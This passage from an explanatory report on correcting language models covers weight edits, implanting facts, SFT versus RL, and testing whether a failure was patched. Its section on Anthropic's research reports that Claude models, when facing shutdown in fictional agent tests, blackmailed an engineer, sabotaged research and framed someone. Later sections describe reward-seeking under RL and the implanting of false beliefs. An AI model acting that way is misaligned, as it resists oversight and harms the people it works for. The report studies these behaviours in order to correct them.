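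The documents worked least well when a fact contradicted basic knowledge. The probability that the original model assigned to a false answer predicted fairly well how effective the training would be. This may be less of a problem for ordinary corrections, because a true fact usually fits the rest of what a model has learned.

Training on so many documents about one topic also made models bring it up too often. After training on false information about Relyvrio, a drug for the disease ALS, a model might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this. Putting a short tag at the start of each synthetic document also helped, by teaching the model to associate the topic with the tag. With these changes, models still mentioned the implanted topics somewhat more often than before. The method also takes much more work than a weight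 edit. The 40,000 documents for each fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

### Combining an edited fact with other knowledge

Classical weight edits do much better in an experiment by Ye and colleagues, who asked questions that required both an edited fact and a second fact. One question asked which famous food people associate with Spike Hughes's home city. After an edit changes that city to Philadelphia, the right answer is cheesesteaks. Earlier tests usually made the model complete a sentence immediately, but Ye and colleagues asked the question in an ordinary chat and let the model write a full reply, without telling it to reason step by step.

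The researchers tested four models, each with one edit at a time. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rated how well each reply used the new fact, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. MEND, one of the methods in the table, trains a second network to predict the change to the weights.

| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
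| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

Most scores for ROME on Qwen3.5 were at one extreme or the other, which the average doesn't show. The judge gave 56.7% of the replies full marks and 24.2% zero, so the model usually either used the new fact properly or didn't use it at all. In 81.3% of the correct replies, the model worked through the first fact before the second. The unedited model answered in much the same way, which suggests that the edited model was using an existing pattern of reasoning. Human raters scored 100 of the replies and mostly agreed with the judge.

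Ye and colleagues argue that an editing method doesn't have to teach every consequence of a fact, because a capable model can work out many of them. The results support this, although they show less clearly that ability matters. Scores rise from the weakest model to the strongest, but there are only four models, and even the smallest scored almost 50 with ROME. Letting models write a normal reply may matter as much as using a better model. But the sentence-completion tests also used a different scoring method, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the chat format.

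A reply that uses an edited fact correctly can still contain new errors. Researchers used MEMIT to edit Qwen3.5 to place Wanne-Eickel Central Station, which is in Germany, in Switzerland. When they asked about the official languages of the station's country, the model correctly listed Switzerland's four: German, French, Italian and Romansh. It also placed the station in the canton of Aargau, which was not part of the edit.

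These results also don't show that subject overfitting has gone away. A model that links Spike Hughes to Philadelphia in every context will still do well on a question about food from his home city, because the first step in answering is to recall Philadelphia. To detect the overfitting, a tester would have to ask about his profession in the same chat format. Ye and colleagues tested such questions only by comparing probabilities.

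The way these edits work may also explain why Slocum and colleagues got such poor results from AlphaEdit. Ye and colleagues' questions name the edited subject, which produces the key that the edit depends on. A question about safety in a bakery may never produce the key for the best temperature for baking a cake. Slocum and colleagues also implanted much more complicated facts, and Ye and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other.

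### Thousands of edits

A developer who relied on weight edits would need to make many of them, and the damage builds up. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate under realistic scoring fell to about 9%. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on all three models, while a form of fine-tuning averaged 40.5%. A smaller test showed how this happens, with the model losing the first batch of facts as MEMIT added new ones.

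AlphaEdit holds up through more edits, but it also has a limit. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed its main results after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, all four models tested preferred the new answer to the old one only about 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers suggest the method may have run out of free directions. However, they couldn't explain why GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits and Llama 3 8B had partly recovered.

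Other abilities declined too. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. The model also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

The method did well on Qwen2.5 3B but had almost no effect on Phi-3. It performed poorly on Gemma 2, possibly because Gemma 2 rescales a layer's output before passing it on, which the calculation doesn't allow for. Suresh and Hariharan found that after 2,000 edits, models often wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores looked excellent. They couldn't tell whether the edits or a fault in the published software caused this.

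*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) introduces GLIME, a method meant to make long series of edits more useful. GLIME fine-tunes the model on each new fact while also training it to prefer good answers to unrelated questions. It repeats some earlier edits and avoids changing the weights in directions that mattered for them. After a full series of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the model correctly answered 80.0% of reworded questions with GLIME, compared with 51.4% with AlphaEdit. On questions that required several facts, it scored only 18.4% with GLIME and 7.9% with AlphaEdit.

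Those scores are far below the ones Ye and colleagues reported after single edits, although the questions and scoring were different. Neither group tested whether a chat model could combine facts as well after thousands of edits as after one.

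## When does training on corrections teach more than the corrected answers?

Training on corrections teaches more than the corrected answers when the examples share a rule the model already partly knows, and differ enough in other ways that learning the rule is easier than memorising each example. Weight edits are designed for individual facts, so developers who want to correct a skill or a pattern of behaviour usually use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In experiments with both methods, the variety and content of the examples often matter more than their number.

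### Two ways to fit the same correction

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps. For each token of an example answer, the software calculates how the model's prediction error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller. These rates of change form the gradient. The software then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to its rate of change. It applies this same calculation to every weight, so it doesn't distinguish between memorising an answer and learning a rule.

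A much simplified model shows what follows from this. Suppose the score of the right answer to question $i$ rises by

$$s_i = c\,r + m_i$$

where $r$ is the growth of a shared rule, such as counting letters one by one, and $m_i$ is the growth of a memory that only question $i$ uses. The number $c$ is how strongly the questions activate the rule, so it is small if the model barely knows it. In each round of training on $n$ different questions, every memory gets one push and the rule gets $n$ pushes, each of size $c$. The rule's share of the gain is therefore

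$$\frac{n c^2}{n c^2 + 1}$$

A new question has no memory of its own, so this share is also the carry-over, measured in scores.

| Different questions in training | Rule well known ($c = 1$) | Rule barely known ($c = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Adding copies of one question doesn't have this effect. All the copies use the same memory, which is updated as often as the rule, so the share stays at the value in the table's first row however many copies there are.

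Real networks are far more complicated, and the table doesn't predict results for any of them. It also leaves out the problem that the same examples may fit more than one rule. Training on "strawberry", "cranberry" and "raspberry" strengthens the rule "answer three" as much as the rule "count the letters", until someone adds "blueberry", which has two "r"s.

Ordinary fine-tuning also pushes hardest where the model knows least. If the model gives the example's next token a probability of $p$, the push on that token's score is $1 - p$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, explain the problem by comparing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). Fine-tuning on an answer $y$ has the same average effect as RL that gives a reward of $1/p(y)$ for producing exactly that answer and nothing for any other:

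$$p(y) \times \frac{1}{p(y)} \times \nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \log p(y)$$

Standard fine-tuning implicitly gives a very large reward to examples the model would hardly ever write. Wu and colleagues cancel this effect by multiplying each token's loss by $p$, the probability the model gives that token, which changes the push towards the token from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. The push falls from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 1%, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 for one at 50%. Training then mostly strengthens tokens to which the model already gives a moderate probability. This one-line change beat standard fine-tuning on several difficult tests of maths, coding and tasks with images, but it would probably be a poor way to teach a fact the model has never seen.

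### A card game and a city walk

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained an open model, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, on two tasks and then tested it with the rules changed.

In the first task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model followed written directions through city streets by looking for landmarks. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with turns such as "slightly left". Every prompt included the rule to use, so the model had all the information it needed.

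Chu and colleagues also ran tests that changed only what the model saw. They trained it on black suits and tested it on red ones, or trained it on New York City routes and tested it in cities around the world. The table gives all the results as percentages. Both methods started from the same briefly fine-tuned model, and they used equal amounts of computing in the tests with new rules.

| What changed after training | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
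|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Kind of direction, text only | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Kind of direction, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The card scores count solved puzzles, while the scores for new kinds of direction count correct single steps. SFT made the model worse every time. The 1.3% score is lower than a model should get by picking turns at random, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but here the model seems instead to have learned to ignore one line of the prompt because that line never changed.

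RL improved every score, though by very different amounts. With new card values, the model still failed about 85% of the puzzles, and its gains there depended on retries. After each wrong answer, checking software reported what was wrong and the model could try again. RL raised the score on the new card values by about 6 points when Chu and colleagues allowed ten rounds of checking, but by only about half a point with one round and the same computing budget.

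RL also made the model better at recognising the cards in an image, while SFT made it worse. The researchers suspect that SFT trained the model mostly on the many arithmetic tokens in each example and too little on the few that named the cards.

### When fine-tuning generalises too

Later experiments indicated that much of the failure to generalize came from the training examples. Lin and colleagues used varied instructions, which didn't hurt the models' results on the original version of the task. For harder versions, they used worked reasoning, which improved results on arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, hands of five cards instead of four, and larger grids in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

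Ren and colleagues point out that the studies behind the slogan used different conditions. Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning, and another group trained only briefly. Many comparisons also measure whether training damages old abilities, which is a separate question from whether it teaches new ones.

The number and source of the answers also matter. Hou and colleagues first ran SFT with one correct solution per problem, using one set of solutions from Qwen3-14B and another from a version of the trained model that had already been through RL. Neither set matched RL, but training on the second generalised much better than training on the first, even though Qwen3-14B was the stronger model.

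SFT improved a lot when it was given as many correct solutions as RL had used, but it caught up with RL only when the total number of attempts also matched. Hou and colleagues think the larger sets cover more ways of solving the problems. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images, also attributes the gap to the training data and tries to close it by filtering the examples.

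### What reinforcement learning can't reach

Unlike SFT, RL can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. For example, when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, the Llama model wrote long, rambling replies from which the software couldn't extract an answer, and every RL run failed to improve. RL also failed when they started from a model with too much fine-tuning, which kept applying the training rule regardless of the prompt.

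The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for the speed of this kind of learning. If $R$ is the average reward, it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe and $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards (their standard deviation) among several answers to the same prompt. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model is right with probability $p$, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is 0.5 for a model that is right half the time, about 0.1 for one that is right 1% of the time, and zero for one that is never right. In the last case RL has nothing to work with, and someone has to supply an example.

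The Beam researchers fitted the constant on a single run, then compared predicted and actual gains across 318 runs. The correlation was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. They could also predict how common a behaviour would become from how often it appeared after fine-tuning and how much the reward favoured it. A developer could use this method before starting RL to check whether the corrected behaviour is common enough to grow and whether the reward favours it over the fault.

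### Why good examples weren't enough for Claude

Conduct is harder to correct than card games, because nobody can list all the situations in which a model might behave badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of datasets for correcting conduct. It examines a fault that Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model working as an agent, reading emails and using software by itself, found out that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

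At the time, almost all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in situations this training didn't cover, the model relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

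The researchers first tried the obvious correction, training on scenarios very similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each offering the model an unethical way to reach its goal. Another model checked the replies and kept only those in which Claude had resisted. The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these examples, or 30 million tokens. This reduced its average rate of misconduct in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

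Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind had similar trouble with filtering in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* They studied a version of Gemini that had been through SFT but not RL. It sometimes resorted to blackmail in the same kind of test and got confused about dates. They traced both faults largely to the model that had written Gemini's training answers. Having a different model answer certain small sets of prompts removed the faults, but deleting those prompts did not. Traces of a fault can apparently survive in examples that look fine, so a developer may need to replace the answers and not just screen them.

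Kutasov and colleagues got much better results by changing the answers while keeping the same kind of scenario. When Claude generated the replies, they added instructions to its system prompt. The most effective version told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model saw only the scenario and the improved reply. (Anthropic's shorter account describes this step as rewriting the replies.)

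The new replies made the same choice as the old ones but explained it more fully. In one, an AI faced an unfair measure of its performance and could alter the data. It reasoned that this would be falsifying records, agreed that the measure was inadequate, and planned to object through the proper channels. Training on replies like this reduced misconduct to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples, so the improvement didn't come from having more examples. Expanding the best dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced misconduct to about 1%.

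A model can easily fit a bare refusal by learning a narrow habit, such as never using personal information from an email. Such a habit is less able to fit an explanation, because the model must also predict the reasons, which apply in many other situations. Anthropic favours a similar account. But the added instructions could also have changed the replies in other ways, such as their tone or how carefully they considered the options. The experiment shows that the content of a good answer matters, but it is weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference.

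### Advice that carried over

The next dataset looked much less like the test. Each example has a user facing a dilemma, who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The model only gives advice, and it has no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its conduct than models trained on either size of the test-like set. The second result matters more for judging whether a correction is general. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on test-like scenarios is risky because it can make misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much outside those scenarios.

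The advice set needed careful writing to have this effect. Claude drafted each user's problem, improved it and wrote a reply, then rewrote the reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without that last step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%, so the topic of the examples did little by itself. Compared with the full process, skipping the improvement of the user's problem raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

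Anthropic used the narrower correction in a product when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios. The model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on those scenarios. These models also differed in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence of cause. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, though Haiku 4.5 was also trained on similar scenarios, which makes its score harder to interpret.

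### Documents, stories and unused tools

Anthropic also tried to teach the values directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, much as Slocum and colleagues had used documents to implant false facts. They added fictional stories about AI characters who behaved well, with narration that explained the characters' thinking. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the set wasn't aimed at blackmail. A large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The 65% isn't comparable with the earlier 22%, which was an average over three tests of a differently trained model.)

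To check whether models had only learned to recite the constitution, the researchers compared how well different versions remembered it with how they behaved. Versions that recalled more of it also gave better answers to open-ended questions and did better on the blackmail test. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they hadn't fully adopted the character they were describing. Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

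The improvements lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them with the constitutional documents, and gave each the same kind of RL for harmlessness. The versions that behaved better before this training still behaved better afterward.

Another experiment changed only the context around the users' harmful requests in the RL tasks. It added more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the request. The model then improved slightly faster on the tests in which it acted as an agent. This kind of variety is easy to add, and it seems to help a model learn that its safety training applies when tools are present.

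Anthropic acknowledges that its tests cover a finite set of situations, so a score of zero doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in others. Most of the experiments used its small and medium-sized models, and other companies may get different results. The researchers don't fully understand why documents work better than chats for teaching the constitution, and they aren't sure whether the stories need to model good mental health, as theirs did, or only kindness.

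OpenAI has reported broad improvements from a different method, using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models and their own training data. After 100 training steps, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, showed more of these traits in subjects left out of the training. It also did better on other tests of conduct and was harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effects were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their data wasn't good enough to improve newer models, which also had less room for improvement.

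### When a correction spreads too far

Training can spread bad behaviour in the same way. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists several later studies that found similar effects. Many used examples of plainly bad behaviour, but one produced broad misconduct from biographical facts that were each harmless. A developer who checks each correction separately could therefore miss a problem that comes from the whole set.

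One hypothesis that Engels and Nanda consider is that training searches for the sort of assistant that would give the answers in the examples. This would explain both the good and the bad cases. An assistant that writes secretly insecure code probably doesn't care about its users, while one that gives thoughtful advice probably does. Minegishi and colleagues propose that strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours, which could explain some of the same results without assuming that training finds a particular sort of assistant.

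RL can also spread an unwanted strategy. A model trained on many different tasks may learn to work out what earns a high score and produce that, even when the user needs something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a mathematical toy model, proposed that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, enough variety could make it dominant no matter how rare it was at the start.

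*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

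Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. With 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, enough to learn methods that suit only that task. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10 attempts at each, but it can use all 10,000 to practice a strategy that works on every task. Such strategies include careful reading and honest checking, but also reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has the advantage where the scoring is faulty, because a model that does the task properly earns less than one that does whatever scores highest.

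Evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose what the grader wanted more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after RL, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too limited, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3.

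This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that varied safety training improves conduct. Variety favors general strategies, and the reward determines which of them training reinforces. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their documents and advice to stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards if its training encourages doing so.

### What to change in a correction dataset

Suppose a model has praised a user's hopeless business plan, and the developer has 1,000 examples in which it criticises similar plans politely. The model could fit all of them by learning to be negative about business plans. The developer should replace many of them with other situations in which honesty is unwelcome, such as a weak essay or a risky medical decision, and include good plans that deserve praise. Lin and colleagues' results with varied instructions support this change, as do the earlier experiments on implanting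 facts with varied documents. But neither involved flattery, and neither shows how many situations are enough.

The replies should also explain the judgment, for example by showing which assumption about sales is unrealistic. For reasoning tasks, direct evidence shows that worked steps help models with harder problems. For conduct, the best support comes from Anthropic's results, although its improved replies differed from the old ones in more than their reasons. Filtering out the flattering replies may leave subtler traces of the habit, so the developer should be prepared to have the replies rewritten by a better model or with clearer guidance. Adding different system prompts and a few unused tools takes little work, but the evidence for it is one experiment with a small effect.

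The case for choosing RL over SFT on principle is weaker. A sensible order is to use SFT until the model gives honest criticism at least sometimes, then use RL if the developer has a reward that distinguishes honest criticism from harshness. If the reward is users' approval, more varied training could teach the model to flatter people about more subjects.

Finally, the developer should keep some kinds of situation out of the training set and use them for testing. Testing only on reworded business plans is not enough, because a model that has become negative about every plan would pass. The test should also include good plans, to catch a model that now criticises everything.

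## How can an outsider tell whether a failure was patched?

If a model improved much more on the famous question than on new questions of the same kind, an outsider has strong evidence that the developer patched the failure. A developer can test a correction on situations left out of the training data, but outsiders don't know what the data contain, so they have to write questions that nobody has published. They also need to know how the model did before the correction. A question spreads online because models get it wrong, so even an unpatched model will probably do better on similar questions that nobody has shared.

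### Three groups of questions

The test compares an older version of a model with a newer one on three groups of questions. The first is the famous question in its original words. The second contains unpublished variants, which need the same knowledge or skill but differ in wording, names, numbers or setting. The third contains matched questions, which are about as hard for the older version but test something else and never became famous. The pattern of gains suggests what changed:

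| What changed | Famous question | Unpublished variants | Matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| A patch | Large gain | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| A general correction of this failure | Large gain | Large gain | Little or no gain |
| A better model overall | Gain | Gain | Gain |

The last row is the reason for including matched questions. New versions usually improve at many things, so a gain on the variants doesn't show that anyone worked on that particular failure.

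A fair test takes six steps:

1. Choose two dated versions of the model and keep the settings the same, including the system prompt, the temperature and the amount of reasoning. This rules out a silent change of version, and a gain that comes only from the settings.
2. Turn off search, code and other tools. With search, a model can look up a famous answer, and with code it can count letters without knowing how a word is spelled.
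3. Write the variants and matched questions before seeing any results, and keep them private. The tester then can't pick variants that happen to fail, and the questions are less likely to end up in training data.
4. Ask each question several times, to see whether a change is larger than the usual variation between tries.
5. Decide in advance what counts as a right answer.
6. Ask both versions the same questions in the same week, and compare the gains.

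Private questions don't stay private for long, because the tester has to send them to the company's servers. It is safer to write new variants for each round of testing. Companies also retire old versions of their models, so someone needs to record a model's answers soon after a failure becomes public.

### The car-wash question

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted a question he had put to four chat assistants. He wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and he asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, although he would need the car there to wash it. The post soon reached Hacker News, a technology forum, where it drew 943 comments.

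*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, published a test of 53 models on February 19. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its choice. Wunderlich gives the counts in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On the first try, 11 models correctly chose to drive. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 gave mixed answers.

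The first try was a poor guide to the next ten. Perplexity's Sonar was right at first and then wrong ten times in a row, while GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten. Even ten tries leave some doubt, since a model that is right 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row about one time in 20.

Opper also had a polling company put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better. (Wunderlich writes that people beat 48 of the models, but the scores on the page show 46.) The human result is a reason not to treat one wrong answer as proof that a person or a model lacks common sense.

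Opper ran its test so soon after the post that its results are a reasonable baseline for later versions. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) provides a more precise baseline. In February, Jo asked a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of the runs. It already had the necessary knowledge, so a correction would only have to make it use that knowledge sooner.

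### When the settings change the answer

A system prompt can move the score on this question from one extreme to the other. Jo wrote a short prompt that told the model to describe the situation and the task before choosing an action. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) put the same steps inside the much longer prompt of InterviewMate, an app that coaches people through job interviews. The table shows results from both studies.

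| Model | System prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Short prompt | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Short prompt | 100 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

The long prompt included instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which seem to have made the model answer before it reasoned. In one reply it wrote "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. Someone who tried the question in the app and then through Anthropic's API could easily have concluded that Anthropic had fixed the model in between.

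Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 with the short prompt, but Jo tested only the famous question, so either a patch or a general correction would have produced the improvement. Choosing a temperature to hold the settings steady also turned off Sonnet 4.6's extended reasoning.

InterviewMate had also answered the question from a lookup table, though by accident. The app stored questions with prepared answers and compared each new question with the stored ones. A programming error gave "should i walk or drive" a similarity of 0.95 with "tell me about yourself" because both have 22 characters. The app returned a saved answer without using the language model, so users could not have learned anything about the model from that reply.

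A model's name can be just as misleading. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing test questions in the summer. By the time they ran the full test, requests for that model went to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left it out. Li and colleagues warn that the name they used to reach DeepSeek R1 may later point to a different model. A tester who sent the same questions to the same name before and after such a switch would see a gain and might mistake it for a correction.

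Scoring can also go wrong. Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed every reply that discussed both as ambiguous, so it gave every prompt a score of zero, including the ones that worked.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can choose to drive without noticing that the car has to be there. When Sonar gave the right answer, it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than a short drive. Li and colleagues looked for less obvious cases by changing the distance. They used seven open models, for which researchers can read the probabilities directly, and calculated a score for each distance $d$:

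$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model favours walking. The researchers tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk a short distance and drive a long one. A model that understood the car-wash question would favour driving at every distance, so its score would always be negative and hardly change with distance.

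None of the seven models behaved like that. Their car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as their coffee scores:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models. The need to bring the car reduced every model's preference for walking, but distance still strongly influenced their answers. The table gives results for four of the models.

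| Model | Coffee, 10 m away | Car wash, 10 m away | First distance favouring driving: coffee | First distance favouring driving: car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got the car-wash question right at every distance. But it only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer. Its success also did not hold up in Opper's test, where the model wrote out its answer and was right only once in ten tries.

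A developer could therefore fix a model's answer to the famous car wash question by making the model slightly more likely to recommend driving. The corrected model would also pass any variant in which driving is right, so it would appear to have learned something general. To catch this, a tester needs some variants in which the old answer, walking, is correct, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

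Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions on this principle, covering several kinds of hidden requirement. A small edit to each question removes the requirement and reverses the sensible answer. In one pair, they replaced a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. If $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the requirement is gone, its selectivity is

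$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always chooses the cautious option gets every question of the first kind right, but its selectivity is zero.

A July 2026 test put each question to ten models, seven times per model. Claude Opus 4.6 was always right when the requirement applied. When it didn't apply, the model still chose the cautious option 18% of the time, so its selectivity was 0.82. The other models did this between 12% and 39% of the time, compared with about 10% for human raters.

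A one-sided test would miss the effect of one change to the prompt. When the researchers told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable, its score hardly changed in cases where the requirement applied, but it chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often when the requirement was gone. An automatic grader made a similar mistake when the researchers told it about the requirement. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the requirement no longer applied.

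### What the car-wash results show about patching

Sixteen of the 100 pairs have the same structure as the original: some object has to be at the destination. These were the hardest for most models. GPT-5.4 got 47% of them right when the requirement applied, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout got 28%. One question asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the models chose to drive only 46% of the time. The original question had been public for five months, but if these models had been trained on it, the training had evidently not taught them the general point.

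Claude Opus 4.6 got all of these questions right. It had also passed all ten of Opper's tries four days after the original post, which left very little time for anyone to patch it. Because it answered both the famous question and new ones correctly, there is good evidence that it didn't depend on a patch.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show why a baseline is necessary. It failed the original question 20 times out of 20 in February, then got 69% of the fresh questions right in July. Both studies used the same dated version, so a correction can't explain the gap. Li and colleagues used a different format, with two labelled options, which may have contributed. But we should also expect a large gap in this direction when people share only the questions that models fail. A patch would tend to produce the opposite gap, with the model doing better on the famous question than on the fresh ones.

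These ten models did not include the leading ones of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. If a newer model gets the original question right, that alone is weak evidence that it has learned the general point.

### A variant can fail without a patch

In 2022 a LessWrong commenter suspected that GPT-3's answer to one of Smith's questions was handwritten, because small changes to the question changed the answer. Such changes can also alter the answers of models that nobody has patched. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a short puzzle that gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too.

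They wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers and asked GPT-4 each one 60 times. It was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. If the version it could solve had been the famous one, the result would have looked just like a patch.

To check whether the numbers or the family relationships were confusing the models, the researchers kept the puzzle's opening but asked easier questions, such as how many siblings Alice has. Models that had failed the original puzzle answered these well whatever the numbers were. They struggled only when they had to combine these simple steps, and their success then depended on details that shouldn't matter.

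A tester therefore needs to try many variants and to know how much an unpatched model's results vary between them. A single variant, such as another berry in place of "strawberry" or another errand in place of the car wash, isn't enough.

### A famous puzzle and an unpublished one

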